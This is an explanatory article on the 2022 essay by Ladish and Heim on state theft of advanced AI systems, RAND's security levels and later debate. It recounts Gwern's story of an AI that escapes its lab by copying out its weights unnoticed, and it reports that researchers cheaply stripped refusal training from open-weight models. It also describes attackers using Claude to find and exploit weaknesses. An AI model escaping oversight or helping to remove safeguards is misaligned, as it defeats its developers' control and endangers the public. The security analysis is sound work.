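# Ladish and Heim's 2022 warning about the theft of advanced AI systems

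## The 2022 post and its background

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* is an essay by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim about the theft of advanced AI systems. They posted it on 2 May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can, and on LessWrong, a related forum long interested in AI risk. They predicted that capable governments would hack the organisations developing the most powerful AI. They argued that such thefts would raise the risk of catastrophe and that preventing them would take an extraordinary effort. The essay is short and contains no original research. It matters mostly as an early, compact statement of a problem that RAND, an American research institute, later broke down into graded security levels.

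### Authors and readers

Ladish worked on the security team at Anthropic, a company that builds large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text). Before that, he had been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, run security for the cryptocurrency company Reserve and started a consultancy. He had also spent a couple of years studying catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

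Heim was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, where he worked on the hardware behind AI and what it means for policy. He studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich, according to his OECD profile page. He told readers that he had never worked full-time in security.

Ladish and Heim wrote in a personal capacity. Still, their argument applied to Anthropic, among other companies, and Ladish's biographical note at the end of the post mentioned that Anthropic's security team was hiring. Ladish left Anthropic later in 2022. Heim later led research on computing power at RAND, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim* page.

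Ladish and Heim addressed what they called the AI alignment and governance community. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and governance researchers study how companies and states should handle the technology. Most of these readers already thought that AI might kill everyone, so Ladish and Heim spent only a few sentences on that premise. They wrote that most existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) probably comes from technologies people have yet to build. They ranked AI first, with biotechnology some way behind. A reader who rejects this premise can still accept much of what they wrote about hackers, but will see less reason for the extraordinary effort they called for.

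### The 2019 post and the state of the field

The 2022 essay was a sequel, and its central claim was not new. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019), published on 20 June 2019, had urged people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCR) to consider becoming security professionals. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, already expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing sophistication. They thought theft could put the most advanced AI into malicious or careless hands and make races between developers more dangerous. As far as they knew, this was a common view among people who had spent several years on the subject.

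Much of the 2019 post is about a hiring problem. Open Philanthropy had begun looking in February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and sixteen months later it had found nobody. Senior people in the field kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a seller's market. Good candidates could choose among jobs managing large teams, with six- or seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy was offering an odd role with little prestige. They guessed that there was demand at the time for 3 to 15 security experts focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and that it was "plausible" it would pass 75. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

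Ladish gave feedback on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, and Muehlhauser gave feedback on Ladish and Heim's 2022 post, which also drew on his list of security breaches. They were part of a small circle of people who read each other's drafts, so the agreement between the two posts is weak evidence that either is right. The posts differ in emphasis. Zabel and Muehlhauser covered biological risks as well as AI and were mainly trying to recruit people, while Ladish and Heim concentrated on AI and on why its developers would be so hard to defend.

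How few people were doing that defending is clear from Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He recalled that when he wrote the essay, he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, both of them part-time, and that he was spending his effort on finding more people for the field. (By the time of the talk the team had a few dozen members.)

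The recollection needs a small qualification. On 31 March 2022, a month before the essay came out, Rob Wiblin interviewed Nova DasSarma for The 80,000 Hours Podcast and introduced her as Anthropic's lead systems architect, responsible for information and computer security. She described her role as more on the infrastructure side. Both accounts are probably fair. At a young company where engineers handle security alongside other work, the size of the "security team" depends on who is counted.

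### What Ladish and Heim wrote

Ladish and Heim begin by explaining why security matters for the long term. Following NIST, the American standards agency, they define information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. This definition covers sabotage as well as theft, but they write almost entirely about theft.

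Ladish and Heim fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be stolen. They don't define AGI precisely or give a date for its arrival. Judging by how they use the term, it means future AI powerful enough either to wipe out humanity or to bring about a stable future without further risks of that size.

Ladish and Heim use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to show how large an AI system's attack surface is. The attack surface is all the points at which somecould attack a system, whether through its software, hardware, suppliers or people. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The code usually runs on cloud servers, other systems handle the training data and testing, and outsiders reach the finished model through an API, an interface that grants limited access. All of this relies on a great deal of software written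 by others. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, alone has more than 20 million lines of code. A malicious browser plugin or a compromised antivirus program could steal source code.

The people may be easier to attack than the machines. A hacker can trick a developer with a fake message, take over the phone number that receives login codes, or talk a help desk into resetting a password. There are many ways in, but how often any of them would work depends on who is trying.

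Ladish and Heim therefore set out a threat model, a statement of which attackers, with which resources, a system must withstand. They mainly distinguish between criminals and states. They think protecting a modern AI project from ransomware gangs and extortionists is difficult but not extraordinarily so, while protecting it from a state actor, meaning a government agency or a group working for one that carries out hacking or espionage, is extremely difficult. They expect states to target AI projects for three reasons: AI has military uses, the companies own valuable intellectual property, and governments may conclude that AGI itself is a strategic prize. They also consider chip and software suppliers to be targets, along with governance researchers who seem to know something about systems under development.

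DasSarma grouped attackers in much the same way when she spoke to Wiblin, but added a group for individuals, including a company's own staff. She also said that the more attackers a company defends against, the harder it becomes for its own people to work quickly and share things. Ladish and Heim mention this only in passing, as "difficult tradeoffs".

The breaches they cite run from the expensive to the embarrassingly cheap:

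- Pegasus, a hacking tool from the Israeli firm NSO Group, could take full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. States paid millions of dollars for it.
- In 2020 hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates among others. The culprits were probably teenagers.
- In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which may also have consisted largely of teenagers, broke into NVIDIA, an important designer of AI chips.

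None of these examples involves a government stealing an AI model, and Ladish and Heim had no such case to cite. They support the more general point that attackers much weaker than a state still succeed against organisations with money and good reasons to be careful.

The part on the "security mindset" turns from protecting AI against thieves to protecting people against AI. It opens with a sentence from Schneier on Security's *The Security Mindset* (2008), in which the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with people like himself, who think about how to make them fail. The rest draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky describes ordinary paranoia as imagining attacks and blocking each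 one. A programmer with that habit hides the password file somewhere hard to reach, while one with the security mindset distrusts the assumption that nobody will read the file, and so stores only a one-way scrambled version of each password, which the computer can still use to check logins. Ladish and Heim apply this to a model that writes code and whose abilities are uncertain. In their example, its developers worry that it could be a security threat, put it in a Docker container (a common way of running a program in its own compartment on a computer) and consider the matter settled. These developers have failed to apply the security mindset, because their safety now depends on the model being unable to get out, and they don't know what it is able to do.

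Ladish and Heim end the essay by urging an early start, warning that security is hard to add later. Yudkowsky makes the same point at length in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the follow-up dialogue that they also quote. He argues that every part of a system that an attacker can reach must be built robustly from the start, which takes extra time. For now, Ladish and Heim ask readers to keep devices and software up to date, encrypt their communications and use strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They ask organisations to train their staff and run background checks as well.

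Ladish and Heim argued that AGI developers would need much stronger security, roughly that of a national government, but didn't say what that would involve. They stressed awareness of the threat over any particular control, offered to help organisations that wrote to them, and promised a second post about careers.

### A missing story and a missing word

Ladish and Heim remark that concrete scenarios help, but their essay does not include one in which spies steal an AI system. Instead, it refers readers to a recent piece of fiction by Gwern, a writer on AI and other subjects. The description fits Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which has no human thief either.

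In the story, a researcher at an invented company called MoogleBook starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. Overnight the AI comes to suspect that it is "Clippy", the villain of a cautionary tale in its training data. It finds a badly written website, breaks in through a standard flaw and copies itself to an outside server. The alarms meant to catch large transfers don't go off when 50 terabytes of data leave, and nobody is watching the logs at three in the morning. The security failures are plausible enough, and some would help a human intruder just as much. But Gwern describes an AI that escapes, whereas most of Ladish and Heim's essay is about people who break in.

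The other surprise is that the word "weights" never occurs in the body of the essay, though it does occur in Gwern's story, where Clippy copies out weights. Ladish and Heim write about stealing language models, source code, chip designs and strategic information. Later discussion of AI theft is largely about weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's structure, can run the model without its developer.

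Ladish and Heim almost certainly knew that model weights could be a target for theft. DasSarma had just explained to Wiblin that a few gigabytes of weights might cost millions to produce, which makes them very appealing to steal, and a thief who wanted GPT-3 itself would have needed its weights. The 2022 post covers more than weights, so citing it as a warning about weights alone understates its scope.

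Ladish told Daniel Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that source code is probably even more important to protect than model weights from the standpoint of catastrophic risk, although by then he had put "model weights" in the title of his talk. Code is also harder to guard because it takes up far less space than the weights and more employees need to work with it. Filan pointed out that a thief with only the code still has to find the computing power to train a model, while someone who steals the weights gets a model that is already trained. Ladish ranked code higher because he thought the greatest danger comes from someone going on to build a more powerful system than the one they stole.

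## How theft could lead to catastrophe

Ladish and Heim never set out their argument step by step. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. AGI could cause human extinction, so the people who develop it need to be extremely cautious.
2. States will want AGI for military, economic or strategic reasons, and what they believe about its value matters more than its real value.
3. They will therefore hack the developers of AGI, the developers' suppliers and even governance researchers.
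4. A successful theft gives powerful systems to less cautious people and puts more competitive pressure on everyone else.
5. Better security makes both of these outcomes less likely.

Most of the essay is about premises 2 and 3. It gives a couple of sentences to premise 4, which has to connect theft to catastrophe, so most of what follows explains how one would lead to the other.

### Why states would want it

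Ladish and Heim acknowledged that experts disagree about how to reach AGI safely, but thought experts tend to agree that developing, testing and deploying it requires extreme caution. The worry about competitive pressure depends on that need for caution, because a developer that cuts testing short does little harm if untested AGI isn't very dangerous. The worry about misuse assumes less, since a stolen model that helps hackers or weapon makers would do harm even if no AI could ever wipe out humanity.

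The military motive applied even to systems short of AGI. Ladish and Heim noted that China had aimed automated propaganda at Taiwan's 2018 elections and might want a language model such as GPT-3 for similar work. They thought that Codex and AlphaCode, two early systems for writing code, might be useful as hacking tools. On the economic side, AI companies had raised $216.6 billion, including at least a couple of billion for companies specifically pursuing AGI. The strategic motive troubled them most. Militaries and intelligence agencies can read the same arguments that persuaded the essay's readers, such as those in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and may come to fear that a rival will build AGI first, as states feared with nuclear weapons.

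A state's decision to spy on AGI developers depends on how decisive it believes AGI will be, even if it misjudges the technology's power or danger. Ladish and Heim conceded that states might think AGI too far off to be worth the trouble, but they expected developers to produce more and more useful applications along the way, some of which would attract spies by themselves.

As an example of whom spies would target, Ladish and Heim cited a campaign in which Chinese hackers went after more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. Chip suppliers are also attractive targets because a country that cannot buy advanced chips under export bans might learn to make them from stolen designs.

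### Why the weights are the prize

A thief who wants a working model has to take its weights or pay to reproduce them. RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated $0.005 or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Developers have long since surpassed these models, but the figures illustrate how a thief could avoid the large cost of training and pay only to run the model.

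At $0.005 per thousand tokens, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for at least 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words at RAND's rate of four tokens to three words. (RAND also gives the running cost as "roughly $0.0065 per word", which must be a mistake for "per thousand words".) A thief with $1 million could get at least 200 billion tokens out of the stolen model.

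The sum leaves out the cost of the break-in and the data and research that went into the model, which the thief gets for free. RAND thinks a thief might also infer the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, from the weights.

Stolen model weights are easier to use than most stolen secrets, because the thief can start running the model almost at once. Ladish contrasted them with the F-35 fighter when he spoke to Filan. Chinese hackers stole plans for the aircraft and learned a good deal from them, but nobody can build a fighter from plans alone, because so much of the knowledge is in the people and factories that make it.

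RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to defend than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Its focus therefore doesn't only reflect which theft would do the most damage.

### How a theft adds to the pressure

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six of those months on safety testing. It can finish the tests and still release its model six months before the rival has anything comparable. If the rival steals the model and takes a month to get it running, the lead shrinks to one month. If the developer still tests for the full six months, the rival will have been using the model for five months by the time the tests end. To stay level, the developer would have to cut testing to one month.

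This assumes that the developer cares about being first and knows about the theft, or at least suspects it. If the theft goes unnoticed, the developer carries on testing, but the rival is already using a system that nobody has finished checking. Fear of theft could do some damage even if no theft occurs, because a developer that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to use it while it lasts.

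The example also treats a lead lost to theft as lost for good, which may be wrong. Ladish told Filan that someone with GPT-4's weights could immediately offer a successful competitor, but would still find it hard to train the next model without OpenAI's source code and engineers. Rivals had taken a long time to match GPT-4, he said, though as far as he could tell they had not been short of computing power. On this view, the developer in the example would regain much of its lead when its next model was ready.

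In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and, by its own admission, hasty blog post, Banerjee agrees that weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about how to build one, but describes an important exception in which stealing them would help the thief build the next model. Companies may use a model internally before they release it, and such a model might speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the company it stole from.

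Stolen source code would help a thief more directly than stolen weights, which is why Ladish ranked it higher. He was considering a case where developers deliberately hold off on making their models stronger, to allow time for safety work, while a thief uses the training code to do so anyway.

Readers raised several objections to the essay's claim that theft makes races worse. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that espionage can also calm a race, because people who learn that their competitors are far behind may be less tempted to cut corners. This is true in some cases, but it depends on what the spies steal. A report that its competitor is a year behind would reassure the leader, but the report would be out of date if the competitor then stole a copy of the leader's model.

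A commenter on LessWrong doubted that espionage mattered much, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads that way. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked which secrets were worth keeping when most methods appear in detailed papers and others had already built open versions of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. A reply in the same thread agreed that the leading companies still published a lot, but argued that norms were changing. It cited OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights at first as an early sign.

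Both objections were fair descriptions of 2022, but they are about ideas. By RAND's figures, someone who had read every relevant paper would still have needed tens of millions of dollars to train a model like GPT-4, and stealing the weights avoids that expense. The LessWrong commenter seems to have seen part of the problem, adding in an edit that misaligned AIs obviously should not leak.

Another reader on LessWrong wondered whether the threat of theft might deter companies from expensive training runs, since a rival could copy the result, and so slow the race down. Someone replied that film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to copy. Later spending on AI supports this reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars each and mentions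 pledges of $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

### What a thief can do with the model

In his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish also asked what happens if the stolen model is well-behaved. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Palisade Research, the nonprofit Ladish went on to lead, tested how well this training lasts when someone else has the weights. For a few hundred dollars, its researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released publicly, while keeping its ability to follow instructions.

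The low price makes sense if safety training suppresses harmful information in a model without erasing it. A model absorbs a lot of harmful material in its initial training on internet data, and is later trained not to repeat it. Ladish told Filan that his group seemed to have disabled this later training, and he was confident that the altered model would discuss dangerous subjects their training examples had never mentioned. He also said that Llama 2 wasn't capable enough to help much with most of them. The experiment is good evidence that a thief could remove the safeguards, but weak evidence about how much harm would follow.

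Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that still work after a model is stolen. They test these safeguards on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a reasonable stand-in for theft because the downloader has the same control over the model as a thief would.

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. The best methods for making a trained model forget something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has been enough to break some methods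 of this kind. The result for filtering is now in doubt too, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that much of the apparent resistance may disappear when the attacker prepares the model differently.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. OpenAI's result is less reassuring about theft, because the tests measured only what these altered models could do, and a thief who could choose would take a more capable model.

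*Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written summary of an independent evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a tester who cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with about ten hours' work and less than $500 of computing. The modified model kept its core capabilities. If the summary is accurate, removing the safeguards cost about as much as it did for Llama 2, although Moonshot's model was far more capable.

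A thief would also escape the safeguards that run outside the model, on the company's servers. Companies increasingly filter what users send to their models and what the models send back, and they watch for abuse.

Then there is the character of the thief. Ladish argued that most plans for handling powerful AI rely on the developer being careful. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research, but the same systems could also work on making AI more powerful. He doubted that anyone under enough pressure to steal such a system would then follow the owner's safety plan. If the safeguards also made the system slower or less useful, a thief who was already behind would gain by taking them out. (Ladish offered this to Filan as an illustration of the incentive. He did not think that alignment would really work as a removable layer.)

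The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related argument that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give companies reasons to deploy their models safely.

The claim that thieves are probably the least careful people is plausible, but it is a guess. A government that steals a model is evidently behind and willing to break another country's laws, but it isn't necessarily reckless with AI. If it took the risk of extinction seriously, it would have its own reasons to keep the system under control. Still, even a careful thief who had the weights but not the developer's test results would have to rediscover the model's faults.

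### When free models are close behind

The objection that has gained the most strength since 2022 is that would-be thieves may not need to steal a model. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best models, the best models' weights are not worth much more than theirs. A thief would also struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more hardware and can run it more cheaply.

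The gap between open-weight and closed models is small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

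These numbers are hard to reconcile with *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which warns that a rival who stole a model's weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". They also change the invented example, because a developer with a four-month lead over models that anyone can download doesn't have six months to spare for testing, even if nothing is stolen. Theft would add to the pressure the developer already faces.

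A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing. The best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

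The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, much as a thief would, so the comparison roughly shows what a hacker would have gained in July 2026 by stealing a leading model instead of waiting a few days to download Kimi K3. The results were preliminary, and even Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

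All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Banerjee thinks those are the ones worth stealing, especially if they speed up research. A thief inside a developer's network could take a model that is still in testing, as the rival does in the example. How much theft matters now therefore depends heavily on how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones.

### Whether better security would help

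The commenter who thought espionage could calm a race also thought it could help arms control. States might use spying, though admittedly an imperfect method, to check that others were keeping to a treaty or an informal agreement on AI. Tight security would make this harder, but the commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

The objection applies more strongly to Ladish and Heim's broad version of security than to a narrow one. An inspector or spy verifying a treaty needs to know what the other side is building and how far it has got, and does not need a working copy. A company could secure its weights while leaving that information accessible. But Ladish and Heim also wanted to protect strategic information, including what governance researchers know about systems in development, and a nervous rival would need to see exactly this information to be reassured.

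A developer may not have enough reason to pay for security even where it would clearly help. Ladish told Filan that OpenAI would survive the theft of GPT-4's weights and remain a very successful company. Filan added that if North Korea got them, OpenAI would probably lose no revenue, assuming North Korea was never going to be a customer. Most of the damage from a theft would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

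## How much security is enough

Ladish and Heim thought the amount of security needed depends on the attacker. They considered criminals hard to stop and states far harder. Their three main breach cases only partly support this view.

The Pegasus spyware is the most relevant case. Governments used it to spy on human rights activists, and Ladish and Heim noted a connection to the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The case shows that a state without brilliant hackers of its own can buy a very sophisticated attack from a company. But the victims were individuals with ordinary phones, so the case is weak evidence about how an organisation that had prepared for a state attack would fare.

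The other two cases involve much weaker attackers. The Twitter hijackers manipulated employees to gain access to internal tools, which made most of the company's other defences irrelevant. Lapsus$ probably used similar manipulation to break into NVIDIA, a case that shows attackers can target AI through its suppliers. Ladish and Heim believed that better practice could have mitigated both attacks or at least made them much more expensive. That is a good reason to fix the basics, but it is weak evidence that states are unstoppable. The Manhattan Project, which failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from Soviet spies, is perhaps their best example of a state beating a serious defence, but they mention it only in passing.

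Ladish and Heim advised starting with basic controls and expecting larger trade-offs as attackers improve. A security team could agree with this advice and still not know what to buy next or when it had bought enough.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's May 2024 report divided attacking operations into five classes, instead of "criminals" and "states", and matched each class with a level of protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It also searched published sources and held workshops where experts could debate the draft estimates.

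They ended up with 38 attack vectors, meaning ways an attacker might get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing someone's credentials
- undermining the access controls
- going around the access controls
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- physical entry
- compromised suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and planted employees

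The researchers looked for a real case of each vector and found one for the vast majority. They included a few others because experts considered them likely or knew of cases that had never become public.

RAND's report covers only the theft of weights, which are costly to produce, cheap to use and easier to defend than the rest of the system. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the file. Training data, by contrast, often comes from public websites. RAND acknowledged that source code, sabotage and misuse through legitimate access also matter.

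The table gives the upper limits for each class of operation (OC) and a couple of typical measures from the matching security level (SL).

| Class of operation | People and time | Budget | Matching level and typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
| OC2: professionals looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
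| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or one insider | $1 million | SL3: restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists for a year, with state resources | $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for employees |
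| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | SL5: weights stored on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates, although they have far less money and skill, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

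The biggest improvement on the 2022 essay is splitting "state actor" into more than one category. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, which have budgets up to a hundred times larger. A developer therefore has to ask both whether a state wants its model and how badly.

RAND also worded its definitions more cautiously at the top of the scale. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers (or most of them, at SL2 and SL4), while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

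### What the scores mean

RAND scored every attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of operation. A 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success and a 5 means more than 80%, with steps of 20 percentage points in between. Success means getting closer to the weights, though the attacker may still be far from obtaining them. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security.

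For bribery, the scores are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. A lone hacker with $10,000 will probably fail to buy an employee's help, while a crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance, and so does a standard state operation. The scores also helped to decide where each defence belongs. A measure against a given attack enters at the first level whose attackers score above 1, which for bribery is SL3, and SL3 is where the insider threat programme first appears. Nine of the 38 attack vectors score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. (RAND counts eight in the text, but the table has nine.)

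These numbers are rounded expert judgements. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and they agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The scores are therefore least reliable for the states that worried Ladish and Heim most.

A score of 1 can also seem safer than it is, because it describes only one attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each has a 5% chance, which also earns a 1, the figure is still about 40%. Real attempts aren't fully independent. For example, a company that catches one briber will warn its staff, which makes the next bribe less likely to work.

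In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, applied the same reasoning to employees. If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 people who can read the weights, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten people, it is about 82%. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 employees that well. Even so, the experts RAND consulted disagreed over how many people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

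RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, the chances multiply, so two layers let through 4% of attempts and four let through 0.16%. This works only if the layers are independent, and four layers that the same administrator can switch off count as one.

### Can anyone stop the most capable states?

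Several of the essay's first readers doubted that companies could stop attackers linked to powerful states. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought AI companies could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from at least taking source code, and expected that treaties or deterrence would be needed to prevent such thefts. Another doubted that even the largest technology companies could stop a motivated group linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

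Ladish replied that this was an open question. He expected it to be possible with the right resources and environment, but he called this an untested hypothesis and wanted people to test it. He pointed out that if nobody can secure AGI development, many strategies for making AGI safe are no longer available.

A commenter on LessWrong who had worked at two of the largest technology companies described a truly secure developer. It would design and make its own hardware, run software it had mathematically proved correct, and let no individual control any machine. Changes would need approval from more people than the company might have spies on its staff. The commenter thought this would be so slow and expensive that less careful developers would get ahead. This is a serious objection to Ladish and Heim's argument, because slowing down only the careful developers could make the race more dangerous.

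Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives the best case for trying anyway. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, concedes that the necessary security would cost too much for any one company competing alone, and that companies will probably fail to protect most of their algorithmic secrets. He thinks they can protect the weights of their most capable models, for three main reasons:

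- **The file is very large.** A trillion weights take up a few terabytes, and engineers can build hardware that limits how fast data leaves a building.
- **Few people need it.** Customers and most researchers can use a model, and sometimes even retrain it, without direct access to its weights.
- **Companies can share the costs.** Governments and developers can pay for research that every company then uses.

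Suppose a data centre holds a two-terabyte file and lets out only 10 gigabytes of data a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the file, which would give the defenders a long time to notice. But the allowance also has to cover the model's answers to its users. The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly harm legitimate use.

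Brundage also points to things people already protect well. Nuclear weapons have to be ready for use, yet nobody has stolen one and set it off in New York. The secret keys that underpin secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison with keys is imperfect, because a key is small enough to lock inside a single device, while a popular model has to run on many chips at once. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI, which suggests that the idea is sensible but that nobody had built them yet.

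The experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that past breaches clearly show that standard industry practice is not enough. He thought the pessimists slightly overstated their case, since countries have failed to get information they wanted.

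In mid-2024 RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably take help from the national security community. Work toward SL5 has since begun. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are helping to write a roadmap and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. This suggests that the answers aren't yet known, so Ladish's hypothesis still looks untested.

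Security against OC5 attacks may also be hard to test. A realistic attack at that level needs up to 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, so only a state could stage one. A year without reported thefts wouldn't prove much either, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that has seen no sign of theft may still have lost its weights without noticing. On balance, Brundage's argument justifies attempting this level of security for a few very valuable models, but not a safety plan that relies on achieving it.

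### When the attackers use AI

RAND described its five classes in terms of people, weeks and dollars. By 2026, AI could do much of those people's work. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Anthropic's model Claude vague, unskilled instructions. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. An attacker could now get the same help from an open-weight model running on their own computer.

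The classes are still meaningful. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions, which cover operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of a given size. If one person with AI can do what ten professionals could do in 2024, that person belongs in OC3. The danger is that a company will assume lone hackers are still in OC1 or OC2 and stop at SL2.

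The scores are more out of date than the definitions. RAND marked seven of the 38 attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including manipulation of staff and all five attacks specific to AI, but not the four that involve exploiting software flaws. The scores for those four should be redone, given how often the best models succeeded in the Chrome tests of July 2026.

AI also reduces the effort each attempt takes, so attackers can try more often. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed about 87% of the time. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much AI helps human attackers, advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* warns that a flood of alerts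 could overwhelm the human analysts who sort through them. That would weaken SL3 in particular, because it relies partly on people checking sensitive activity by hand.

States probably gain less from AI than other attackers do, at least for now. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm from AI-assisted attacks, assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview raises the success rate of the three lower tiers of attacker but does little for states, whose operations depend on rare access and long-term stealth. These assumptions aren't evidence that states gain little, but they are plausible, since no model can give a criminal legal immunity or decades of access to communications networks. If they are right, AI is shrinking the gap between criminals and states that Ladish and Heim's argument started from, mostly by making criminals more capable.

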